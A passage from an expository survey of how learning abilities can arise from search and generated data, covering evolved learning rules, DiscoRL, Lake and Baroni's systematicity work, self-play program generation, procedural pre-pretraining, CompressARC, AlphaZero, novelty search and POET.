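With a much wider choice of operations and tasks made from small photographs, the best evolved program reached 84.1% accuracy at telling pairs of objects apart. A two-layer network that people had designed reached 82.2%. Real and colleagues then started from a working network and changed the type of task to see which techniques would evolve:

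| Condition during evolution | Technique that evolved | Runs with the technique | Comparison runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80 training examples | Random noise inside the network, which discourages memorising | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 with 800 examples |
| Only 10 passes through the data | Steps that get smaller as training goes on | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 with 100 passes |
| Ten classes instead of two | Step size calculated from the weights | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 with two classes |

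Engineers had already invented the first two techniques for much the same reasons. The third was unfamiliar, and Real and colleagues could not explain why it helped. Searching on small datasets produces algorithms suited to small datasets, so a search for a general algorithm has to include the full range of conditions the algorithm should handle. The programming language also limited what could evolve. It had no loops, so each layer of a deeper network had to evolve separately.

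Reinforcement learning gives a stronger example of transfer. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) treated it as an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic hand-designed concepts, such as estimates of future reward. In 2025, a *Nature* paper by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues reported that a rule found by automatic search matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several demanding benchmarks.

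Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes an agent's predictions, actions and rewards as input and determines how to update the agent. The network began with random weights, so at first it changed agents at random. A large population of agents used it, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusted the network to increase the rewards they earned. The agents also made some predictions that the researchers had not assigned any meaning. The outer loop turned these into useful signals, some of which predicted large rewards.

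The first version, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. Without further adjustment, it could train new agents in two collections of environments outside its training set. The researchers then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and also tested both versions on the games Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Performance improved with the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience.

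DiscoRL worked in environments where what the agent saw and could do was very different from anything in training, a larger change than AdA ever faced. One likely reason is that DiscoRL transfers only a rule for learning, while AdA must solve a new task in a handful of trials with fixed weights. The rule can be general because each new agent learns the particular skills through long training in the new environment. Those skills still depend on an environment that rewards them, and people had designed both the games and their scoring. It is also unclear how much the result depends on representing the rule as a neural network. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, point to a severe lack of comparisons between different approaches.

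### Learning a withheld task

Withholding one kind of task during training is a direct way to test how far learning transfers. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, did this with a network of 70 simulated neurons. In each trial, the network saw two stimuli one after the other, each 0 or 1, and had to respond with 0 or 1. There are 16 possible rules for matching responses to pairs of stimuli. Miconi withheld the rule "are the two stimuli the same?" and its opposite, which left 14 for training.

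The experiment had three nested loops. Within a trial, the network had to remember the first stimulus. Over a lifetime of 400 trials with one rule, feedback on its errors changed its connections. Over 1,000 generations, evolution adjusted a network's initial connections and how easily each one could change, favouring networks that made few errors in their last 100 trials.

The evolved networks learned the withheld task, matching, from feedback alone, while unevolved ones learned little. Matching was also harder in kind than the 14 training rules. Comparing a weighted sum of the two stimuli with a threshold gives the right answer for each of those rules, but not for matching, which is parity with two inputs. So selection on easier tasks can produce the ability to learn a harder one, much as the selected fruit flies learned to avoid an odour paired with shaking.

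Evolution worked only when the networks' connections could change during life. When Miconi switched this off, the networks failed on the training tasks and on an easier withheld task. The result is still very narrow. The 14 training rules were seven-eighths of all the rules possible in that world, and they all used the same stimuli, timing and feedback. Miconi accepts that such simple tasks arguably test "learning to memorize" rather than general learning, though he regards the difference as mainly one of degree.

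### Combining familiar parts

Language offers a richer test. A child who learns the word "skip" can understand "skip backwards" at once. This ability to combine known parts in new ways is called systematicity, and in 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, claimed to have met the challenge by training an ordinary transformer on tasks that required systematicity.

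Each training episode used a new, randomly generated grammar that changed what the words meant, so memorising their meanings didn't help. In each episode, the transformer saw some examples, such as what to do for "jump", "jump twice" and "skip", and then had to respond to an instruction like "skip twice". To lower its loss across episodes, it had to work out the meanings from the examples and combine them.

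Lake and Baroni then gave 25 people and the transformer the same test, which was to translate instructions in made-up words into coloured circles. After 14 examples, people answered new instructions correctly 80.7% of the time. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers from the most systematic of ten trained transformers, 82.4% were correct, and when it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes. The sampled answers included some of the same errors people made, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. The researchers had mixed errors of these kinds into the training answers at about the human rate, which makes the resemblance less surprising.

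The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that the combinations the transformer faces in the inner loop are missing from the examples it has seen, but in the outer loop each test is drawn from the same distribution of tasks it trained on. The transformer generalises to new combinations because it was trained extensively to do so.

Critics therefore doubt that it has learned systematicity in general. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) gives several examples of the trained model failing to combine parts reliably. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the method may work only on the task used in training, since it is unclear how a network with fixed weights could handle a task with unfamiliar symbols. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment managed that task after a few examples, without having practised it before.

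Lake and Baroni report that their best transformer inferred some rules that had not appeared in training. Their approach also works outside language, as *Compositional-ARC* (2025) shows with abstract puzzles about shapes on a grid. This suggests that the training procedure can be reused when someone supplies a new family of tasks, but it doesn't show that a network trained on one family can handle another.

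The comparison with people is also uneven, because the adults had decades of experience with language and games. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may get similar training from the many activities that require systematic combination. If so, people also acquire the ability from a task distribution, but a far broader one. The 2026 criticism presents Lake and Baroni's own supplementary results as a reason to doubt this explanation. Lake and Baroni designed their model to reproduce adults' skills, not the way people acquire them, so it cannot show where human systematicity comes from.

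### Tasks that nobody labelled

In unsupervised meta-learning, a program makes the training tasks. Kyle Hsu, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn proposed a version for images in 2018. An unsupervised method turns each unlabelled picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups pictures with similar lists. To make a task, the program picks a few groups, labels them at random, and gives the learner some pictures from each. The learner must match another picture to its group. Because the groups' labels change from task to task, the learner has to use the examples. After training, it has to use a few labelled pictures to learn categories that people have chosen.

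Abhishek Gupta and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, using skill discovery to generate the tasks. Each discovered skill became a task with its own reward, and meta-learning trained the agent to learn any of these tasks quickly. In 2019 Allan Jabri and colleagues let the tasks change as the agent improved. Their system grouped the agent's recent visual experience, used the groups as tasks, and repeated the grouping after practice had produced new experience.

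These methods remove the need for a person to label data or write a list of tasks, but meta-learning still depends on p(τ), which the data or the environment now determines. Clusters of photographs follow whichever features the first program picked out, and these could be background colours as easily as kinds of object. Locatello and colleagues' theorem explains why unlabelled images alone can't settle which features are right. The collection of photographs matters too, since photographers tend to put one object in the middle of the picture, and the clusters reflect their choice of subject.

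An agent's environment largely determines what it gains from meta-learning. The tasks that Gupta and colleagues' method generates all share the same physical rules as the later tasks for which it prepares the agent. Practice teaches the agent how its actions affect that environment, which speeds up learning of any new goal there but does not specifically prepare it for an environment with different rules. A designer can draw tasks from a wider source, even the output of random programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did. But tasks can only reward what the environment allows, so no method of inventing tasks will produce one that requires a tool in a room where nothing can be moved.

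## Training from random weights on generated data alone

Computer programs are about the broadest possible source of training tasks, because any pattern a computer can produce is the output of some program. A network trained to predict those outputs would need no text, pictures or games as training data. The idea goes back to Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and several groups have since tried to approximate.

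### Weighing every program

Solomonoff induction treats every program as a hypothesis and halves its weight for each extra bit of length. If program p has ℓ(p) bits, the total weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), where x0 means x followed by 0.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A 20-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 30-bit program might print 01 five times and then only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two candidates, the next bit would have a 99.9% probability of being 0.

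*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) describes such predictions as provably optimal for sequences from any computable process. For example, if a 1,000-bit program produces the data, that program alone contributes 2<sup>−1000</sup> to M(x), however long x becomes, so the total loss, −log<sub>2</sub> M(x), never exceeds 1,000 bits. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability below ½, its loss grows by more than one bit, so this can happen fewer than 1,000 times, even in an endless sequence.

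No computer can calculate M(x), because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever print the next symbol. A time limit removes that difficulty but leaves about 10<sup>30</sup> 100-bit programs to run. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can keep any of the method's optimality properties. The theory therefore offers no guarantee for a practical version, and only experiments can show whether one works.

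Like exhaustive search in Go, Solomonoff induction needs no intermediate skills, because its computation is unlimited.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues do the compute-heavy part once, during training, by meta-learning with random programs as the tasks. If short programs are more likely than long ones, a perfectly trained network would compute the same kind of weighted average as Solomonoff induction, but only over programs within the limits on length and running time. Their networks transferred to algorithmic sources absent from the training data.

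Bloem generated training data from recurrent networks with random weights instead of random programs, according to *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). Models trained on this data could predict real data they had never seen, and larger models did so better. The training also sped up later learning from real data.

Both approaches suffer because most random computations are dull. Cowsik and colleagues use a programming language with 18 instructions and an end marker. If all 19 symbols are equally likely, a particular ten-symbol program, counting the marker, turns up about once in six trillion draws. Cowsik and colleagues therefore train a second network to find useful programs.

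### A generator and a learner

Self-play pretraining starts with two transformers of the same design, both with random weights. One, the generator, writes programs, and the other, the learner, predicts their output one byte at a time.

The programs run on a simple machine with a tape of numbers from 0 to 255. Eight basic instructions let the machine move along the tape, raise or lower the current number by one, repeat a section of the program marked by brackets, and read or write a byte. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for common combinations, such as clearing a cell. Every string of instructions runs without error, since the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops after a fixed number of steps. The read instruction takes a random byte, so one program can produce many outputs.

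Each round of training has three steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds some programs from earlier rounds and some altered copies of programs that earned high rewards.
2. The machine runs all of them, and the learner takes one step of gradient descent on their outputs.
3. The generator's weights change so that programs with higher rewards become more likely. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the starting distribution, in which shorter programs are more likely.

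The reward is the most important choice. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes. They settled on a measure of whether a program would push the learner further in the direction it has already been moving:

r = |⟨∇L(y), P ⊙ (θ<sub>half</sub> − θ<sub>now</sub>)⟩|

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the learner's loss on the output y, θ<sub>now</sub> is its current weights, and θ<sub>half</sub> is its weights halfway through the training so far. P rescales each weight's contribution as the optimiser does. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results.

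In a simplified example that ignores P, a learner has only two weights. Since the halfway point, the first has risen by 2 and the second has not changed. A program that would raise the first weight by another 0.5 scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. A program that the learner already predicts perfectly produces no gradient, so it scores zero. Random bytes may produce a large gradient, but in a network with millions of weights it will mostly point in unrelated directions, so they should score low. High rewards therefore go to programs that the learner has not mastered but that resemble what it has been able to learn.

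### What the reward contributes

Cowsik and colleagues tested the reward on models with about 1 million weights. The table gives the loss in bits per byte on natural data that neither network trained on. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values would give a loss of 8.

| Natural data | Full method | Rewards shuffled among programs | Reward for the measured drop in loss | Random programs, no generator |
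|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.40 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 4.79 | 6.37 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 4.14 | 7.09 |
| Recorded speech, 8-bit | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.67 | 3.93 |
| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.59 | 7.83 |

The method in the last column is the closest to those of Grau-Moya and Bloem, and it does barely better than guessing on text, code and photographs. Larger models trained on random programs also improved, but much more slowly than those trained with self-play. A small learner therefore gains little from access to every possible program unless it has a way to find the right ones.

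In the column with shuffled rewards, every figure is worse than with the full method, which Cowsik and colleagues treat as evidence that the reward matters. But on text, about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs remains after shuffling, and on melodies slightly more. Something besides the reward must produce that part, perhaps the reuse and alteration of earlier programs. On photographs, most of the improvement disappears, so how much the reward contributes varies a good deal with the data.

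The generator did find structure that random sampling missed. Within 512 rounds, it had written programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, in arithmetic that wraps around at 256. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million random programs, a sample equivalent to more than 53,000 rounds even when counting only the new programs.

They also saved copies of the generator at 16 points up to a chosen round and trained a fresh learner on a fixed mixture of programs from all 16. The later the chosen round, the better the fresh learner predicted text, audio and images. It saw the programs mixed together rather than in order, so this gain came from the content of the later programs. The generator needed a changing learner to find those programs, but another learner could benefit from them without going through the same sequence. This supports the claim that a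 system can make its own stepping stones, at least for predicting sequences.

### How far the training transfers

Cowsik and colleagues trained models of several sizes and measured their loss on text, code, images, speech, melodies, DNA and formal proofs, with no training on any of them. For each kind of data they took the best loss for a given amount of computation C and fitted the curve

L(C) = E + AC<sup>−α</sup>

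where E is a floor that more computation would not remove, A sets the scale, and α measures how fast the loss falls towards the floor. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the remaining gap. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which corresponds to 10% to 20% of the gap. The self-play values were also higher for images and audio, but lower for C code and formal proofs.

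The floor is much higher for a model that has never seen text, so a larger α does not mean better predictions. The 1-million-weight models in the table needed 5.34 bits per byte of web text. In *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), a network with 0.69 million weights trained on 10,000 encyclopedia documents needed about 2.5 bits per byte on similar documents. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a modest amount of real text evidently teaches a small network a great deal that self-play does not.

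Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on strings from random grammars. Each training sequence came from one small grammar, whose rules could nest phrases inside other phrases. These models predicted text and code better than the self-play models, but did much worse on images, music, audio and speech. Building in a preference for nested structure helped where the data had that structure. The result is reasonable evidence that self-play is more general than a grammar chosen by hand, and that a more general method predicts any particular kind of data less well than a method suited to it.

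Self-play also produced in-context learning. In one test, the model was given examples of strings and their reversals, then a new string to reverse. It reached almost 100% on this task, on looking up pairs in a list, and on following a series of instructions to store and retrieve items. It also improved at finding the largest, smallest or sum of several numbers. On sums, it first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it added the lower four bits of each number correctly, and by eight it also added the upper four correctly. Models trained on random programs showed little sign of in-context learning, and those trained on grammars did well only at looking up pairs.

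These results come from models with fewer than 25 million weights, which could read at most 4,096 bytes at once. The networks started without human data, but the developers tuned the procedure on real text and DNA. The tests do not involve planning or acting, and larger models might reach limits that small ones don't. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that scaling up may require a programming language that can build reusable parts as the generator develops.

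### Universal structure and particular facts

To explain why a model can get better at predicting text without seeing any, Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure from contingent information. Universal structure includes copying, recursion and building large patterns out of small ones. Contingent information depends on a particular world, such as the fact that Paris is in France. They propose that the loss depends on each separately:

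L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sub>c</sub><sup>β</sup> + C/D<sub>u</sub><sup>γ</sup>

N is the number of weights, D<sub>c</sub> the amount of contingent information in training, and D<sub>u</sub> the amount of universal structure. A, B, C and the exponents are constants to fit, and C no longer stands for computation. Self-play increases D<sub>u</sub> but not D<sub>c</sub>, so the third term becomes a constant that raises the minimum loss. If D<sub>u</sub> grows as a power of training time, the loss falls as it does in the experiments.

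The distinction is useful, but the evidence for this formula is weak. Nobody has measured D<sub>u</sub> separately, and the curve it is meant to explain gets its shape from how D<sub>u</sub> is assumed to grow. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously infer from the similar exponents that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from natural data. But the exponents also depend on how quickly each training method supplies such structure, so they could be similar by coincidence. DNA fits poorly, with an exponent of 0.435 against published values of 0.01 to 0.06. Part of the reason may be that the DNA files use only eight symbols. A model trained on DNA learns this almost immediately, which reduces its loss from 8 bits to 3.

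The boundary between the two kinds of information is also uncertain. Grammars work better for text and self-play works better for images, which suggests that different structures help in different domains. A pattern such as nesting may be common enough to be worth learning in advance even if it isn't useful everywhere.

### A head start on natural data

Other researchers use generated data only for a brief first stage, called pre-pretraining, before training on natural data. This lets them measure how much a network gains from abstract practice without expecting the practice to teach it facts.

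In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues first trained models on formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Gu and colleagues report that a model with 1 billion weights then reached the same final loss on text with 33% fewer tokens than it needed without this first step.

Lee and colleagues generated training data with cellular automata. Each training sequence shows a grid of 12 by 12 cells changing over time. Every cell has one of ten states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A small network with random weights supplies the rule for these changes. Each sequence has a new rule, so predicting the next grid requires working out the rule from the earlier grids.

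After training on 164 million tokens from the automata, models with up to 3 billion weights learned from web text up to 1.6 times as fast. Their perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict, was up to 6% lower. Starting with the automata also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model in early training learns mostly shallow patterns from text, while predicting the automata requires it to infer rules. In support of this, models trained only on automata had 22 times as many attention heads (parts of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens) that find earlier repetitions of a pattern as models with random weights did. Later reasoning improved only slightly, with the share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rising from 36.6% to 37.9%.

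*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared many simple procedures, including sorting, reversing and removing duplicates. Each improved different skills. Practice on nested brackets raised a small model's accuracy at finding an item in a long list from about 10% to 98%, while a cellular automaton helped most with a form of addition. The benefit vanished when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each practice sequence. With the right procedure, 2.1 million tokens of practice replaced 45% of a 655-million-token text corpus, or nearly 300 million tokens.

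| First stage | Weights in the later model | Saving in later training |
|---|---|---|
| Formal languages (Hu and colleagues) | 1 billion | 33% of tokens on text |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | 3 billion | About 38% of tokens on web text, counting the first stage |
| Simple procedures (Jiang and colleagues) | Smaller than 1.3 billion | 45% of tokens on web text, 33% on code, 14% on mathematics |
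| Self-play (Cowsik and colleagues) | 24.4 million | About 35% of tokens on audio, 28% on images |

The groups used different data and stopping points, so the table should not be read as a ranking of the methods. The figures for self-play also leave out the computation used for the self-play itself, which Cowsik and colleagues regard as needed only once because one trained learner can be used for several kinds of data.

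These results fit the definition of an intermediate skill unusually well. Matching brackets lowers the loss during the first stage and speeds up later learning, but it is not the main purpose of a language model. The results show that such skills help, but not that they are necessary, because the comparison models reached the same loss with more natural data. In Cowsik and colleagues' test, the advantage had shrunk considerably by the end of training.

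Training on abstract tasks can help a network learn a later task, but too much of it can hurt. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a network on abstract tasks before it learned to predict the properties of molecules. Training it to reverse sequences reduced its error on one property by 4.8%, even with ordinary training on molecules in between. Without that middle stage, the benefit from four of the five tasks peaked at a moderate amount of abstract training. With the most abstract training, the network often did worse than one that started from random weights, and Friedemann and colleagues suggest that it had become too specialised. The task that helped most was not the one most like molecular data.

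Lee and colleagues found that the best level of complexity for the automata also depends on the data the model is trained on later. Models later trained on web text benefited from automata with more complex behaviour than models later trained on code. If a designer has to choose automata to suit the model's eventual use, that choice brings information about natural data into training, even though the generated sequences contain none.

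### Searching for a better generator

PRECOCIAL automates that selection. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a program that generates strings of abstract symbols. A small network trains on these strings and then on the target data, such as encyclopedia text or solved puzzles. The language model receives the resulting score and rewrites the program. If the new version improves the score, it replaces the old one, and the network continues from its current state. Otherwise, both the program and the network return to their previous state. A search lasts ten rounds.

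Gu and colleagues compared the final programs by training fresh networks on them for equal amounts of time. At the main training budget, the programs from the search gave lower average perplexity than every other generator tested, on all four collections of text and code. Networks trained on these programs needed 17% fewer steps on real data than networks without this training, and 11% fewer than those trained on a hand-written generator that combined rules from earlier research.

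The difference was larger on puzzles. The networks had to stack blocks in a given arrangement (Blocksworld), slide tiles into order (the 8-puzzle), push boxes onto targets (Sokoban), or combine four numbers to reach a total (Countdown). The table shows the average share of new puzzles each group solved.

| Practice before the puzzles | Blocksworld | 8-puzzle | Sokoban | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
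| None | 0% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Hand-written generator | 1.9% | 17.2% | 1.9% | 13.6% |
| Language model's program before the search | 5.3% | 15.6% | 1.3% | 15.6% |
| Program after the search | 21.6% | 24.6% | 8.6% | 16.1% |

Without abstract practice, the networks learned almost nothing about the puzzles that require a series of moves. This resembles the result in Avida, where populations never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions, but the networks' training was short. Nearly all networks in the searches were still improving when training ended. On text and code, the average advantage of practice fell from 1.69 points of perplexity after 2,000 steps to 0.31 after 20,000.

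Gu and colleagues tested whether the language model simply recognised each puzzle and wrote exercises for it. They hid the Blocksworld data, so the model had only its own programs and their scores to work from. None of the 298 rules it added concerned planning, yet the networks still solved 19.6% of the puzzles, compared with 21.6% when the model had the data. Programs selected for Blocksworld and Sokoban also prepared networks for text and code about as well as programs selected for text and code. The search mostly found programs that gave general practice in nesting, handling sequences and keeping track of changes.

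Gu and colleagues compare such a program to an animal's DNA. The comparison is apt because the search scores each program by how well a network learns afterwards, much as natural selection favours genomes whose owners cope well. But PRECOCIAL is far from starting with nothing, since the language model learned to write programs from human text, the researchers told it which families of rules had worked before, and real tasks provided the scores. It shows that, in networks with at most a few million weights, selection on real tasks can find better intermediate skills than people had designed. Gu and colleagues did not compare their programs with self-play, so it is unknown how much the real tasks add to a search without them.

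### Fitting one puzzle at a time

A learner can also skip earlier training and look for structure only in the problem it is solving. Liao and Gu (2025) tried this in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

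Their system, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with a new network of 76,000 random weights. It sees only that puzzle, without the answer, and never uses the training puzzles that come with the benchmark. Gradient descent looks for the shortest description of the puzzle, which roughly means minimising

(bits to describe the network) + (bits to describe what the network leaves unexplained)

A network that has learned the rule needs few extra bits to encode the example grids, and it can then fill in the missing grid. Like Solomonoff induction, this method favors short descriptions, but it uses gradient descent instead of searching through programs.

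CompressARC solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a competition on these puzzles, puts the time at about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Random weights and a handful of examples are therefore enough to solve some problems that people use to test reasoning. Since the system has no other data, any other help must come from the network's design and the way it measures a description's length, both of which people chose.

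The method fails on four out of five puzzles, and it can't improve with practice. It trains a new network for each puzzle and discards it afterward, so the hundredth puzzle takes as much learning as the first, even if its rule combines two rules the system has already found.

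## Search that produces its own intermediate tasks

A self-play program, unlike CompressARC, keeps what it learns, and each improvement also makes its next task harder because it is its own opponent.

### An opponent of the right strength

A beginner who plays only champions loses nearly every game and finds out little about which moves were good. If we ignore draws, the result of a game that a player wins with probability p carries

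−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits of information. That is a full bit when p is ½, but only about 0.01 bits when p is 1 in 1,000. A copy of the learner is about as strong as the learner, so the results stay informative from the first random games to the last.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied this method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Their program, AlphaZero, is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. During training, a tree search explores 800 simulated continuations before each move, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. This gives a second set of move probabilities, **π**. When the game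 ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), gradient descent reduces

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict results, the second trains it to choose the moves that the search favored, and the third discourages large weights. Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the search gives the network slightly stronger play to imitate. As the network improves, the search and the opponent improve too.

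AlphaZero began with random weights and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, on thousands of specialised processors. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation method people had written and tuned. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. During training it also discovered the twelve most popular human openings.

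### What AlphaZero started with

AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The researchers also chose how to represent the games. In chess, the network received 119 grids showing the pieces in recent positions and details such as the right to castle, and its output covered 4,672 possible moves.

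Marcus counts such built-in structure as evidence against the claim of a blank slate, and he also lists convolution, a network design that detects the same patterns anywhere on the board. He concludes that this structure gave AlphaGo Zero part of its strength, because he suspects that DeepMind's less structured Atari program would have failed at Go. DeepMind had not published that comparison, so this part of his argument depends on a guess.

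Some of the built-in knowledge was unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. AlphaZero didn't use this fact, but it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, by 60 games to 40. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves instead of being given the game's rules for its search, though it still used tree search. Marcus's inventory therefore doesn't show how much of the built-in structure a learner needs.

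### Why the skill stayed within each game

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero with showing that a game program can be both general and strong. That generality belongs to the training method, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't take in a Go board. In Chollet's terms, they had one system that could produce three skill programs. Marcus found no evidence that AlphaZero could transfer what it had learned from one game to another, and he suspected that even a different board size would require retraining.

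The system also earned no reward for learning anything more general. A stronger opponent poses harder problems, but only in chess. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that competition at a fixed task will never produce a system that can write poetry and invent mathematics, so the environment has to change along with the learner.

### Searching without a goal

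Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had already questioned whether a learner should aim at a goal at all. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the maze they used as a test, in which evolution has to produce a neural network that steers a simulated robot to a target. The robot can sense nearby walls and the direction of the target. If selection favours robots that finish close to the target, the population often gets stuck in a dead end that is close to the target in a straight line, because robots on the correct route must first move away from the target, which lowers their score.

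Novelty search ignores the target and rewards a robot for doing something new. Its score is the average distance between its behaviour b and the k most similar behaviours found so far:

novelty(b) = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> distance(b, b<sub>i</sub>)

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is defined as the place where it finishes. The first robot to reach a dead end scores well, but the hundredth scores almost nothing, so selection shifts towards robots that finish elsewhere.

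*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a later comparison on mazes of increasing difficulty. In the hardest maze, selection for closeness to the target found no solution in 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from predictions based on recent trends, succeeded in 67. A random baseline never succeeded, so random exploration alone does not explain novelty search's success.

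Lehman and Stanley concluded from such results that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble it. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that the best way to reach such a goal is therefore to collect interesting discoveries without aiming at a particular goal. Microwave ovens, for example, came from research on radar. The history of feathers fits this view, but examples of successful inventions are a biased sample because they leave out the many interesting discoveries that led to nothing useful. Some ambitious projects, such as the Moon landings, also succeeded by working towards a goal.

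The maze is also unusually well suited to novelty search. A finishing position has only two coordinates, so if each is divided into ten parts, there are 100 kinds of behaviour to try. With 20 coordinates there would be 10<sup>20</sup>, most of them useless. The method therefore depends on someone choosing a description of behaviour in which new behaviours are likely to matter.

### POET

POET combines searching for novelty with practicing particular tasks. Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker crossing a two-dimensional obstacle course. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

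The system starts with one flat course and one small network with random weights. It then repeats three operations:

1. It trains each network on the course paired with it.
2. At intervals, it makes new courses by randomly changing the obstacles in courses whose walkers already score at least 200. It keeps a new course only if the existing walker scores between 50 and 300 there, and gives priority to courses unlike those it has already produced. When there are more than 20 active courses, it retires the oldest.
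3. At intervals, it tries the other networks on each course, both as they are and after a little training there. If one does better than the current network, a copy takes over.

The training method is a form of evolution strategies. It adds small random changes ε<sub>i</sub> to the weights θ, measures each variant's score E, and moves the weights towards the variants that did well:

θ ← θ + α (1/(nσ)) Σ<sub>i</sub> E(θ + σε<sub>i</sub>) ε<sub>i</sub>

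Here n is the number of variants (512 in this experiment), σ is the size of the changes, and α is the step size. Wang and colleagues then applied the same training method directly to five courses that POET had created and solved, starting from random weights each time.

| Course | Best score in five direct runs | POET's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | Above 230 |
| Rugged hills | 39.6 | Above 230 |
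| High stumps | 13.6 | Above 230 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 | Above 230 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 | Above 230 |

The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle. Standing still avoided the penalty for falling, and small changes to this behaviour lowered their score.

A hand-made curriculum did better but still failed on the harder courses. It began with flat ground and gradually moved the obstacles towards those of the target course, using as much training as POET had used to reach that course. Wang and colleagues graded courses by how many of three features (stumps, gaps and roughness) were well beyond those of a standard hard course. The curriculum often solved courses with one such feature but failed on those with two or three.

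POET's advantage came largely from moving networks between courses. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then returned this copy to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of further training. Someone designing a curriculum for flat ground would probably not include stumps. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfer in three further runs, POET solved no courses with all three extreme features.

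These results are good evidence that a system can find useful intermediate tasks for itself, but the comparison favours POET because the target courses were ones it had already solved. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. A fairer test of POET as a problem solver would fix a set of hard courses first and then count how many each method solved.

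### When the world runs out

POET could produce only a limited range of courses because it built them from five kinds of adjustable obstacle. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) found in *Enhanced POET* that the original version stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds. They replaced the list of obstacles with a small network that could generate a landscape of any shape and grow more complicated over time. The number of new challenges solved then kept rising throughout runs of 60,000 rounds.

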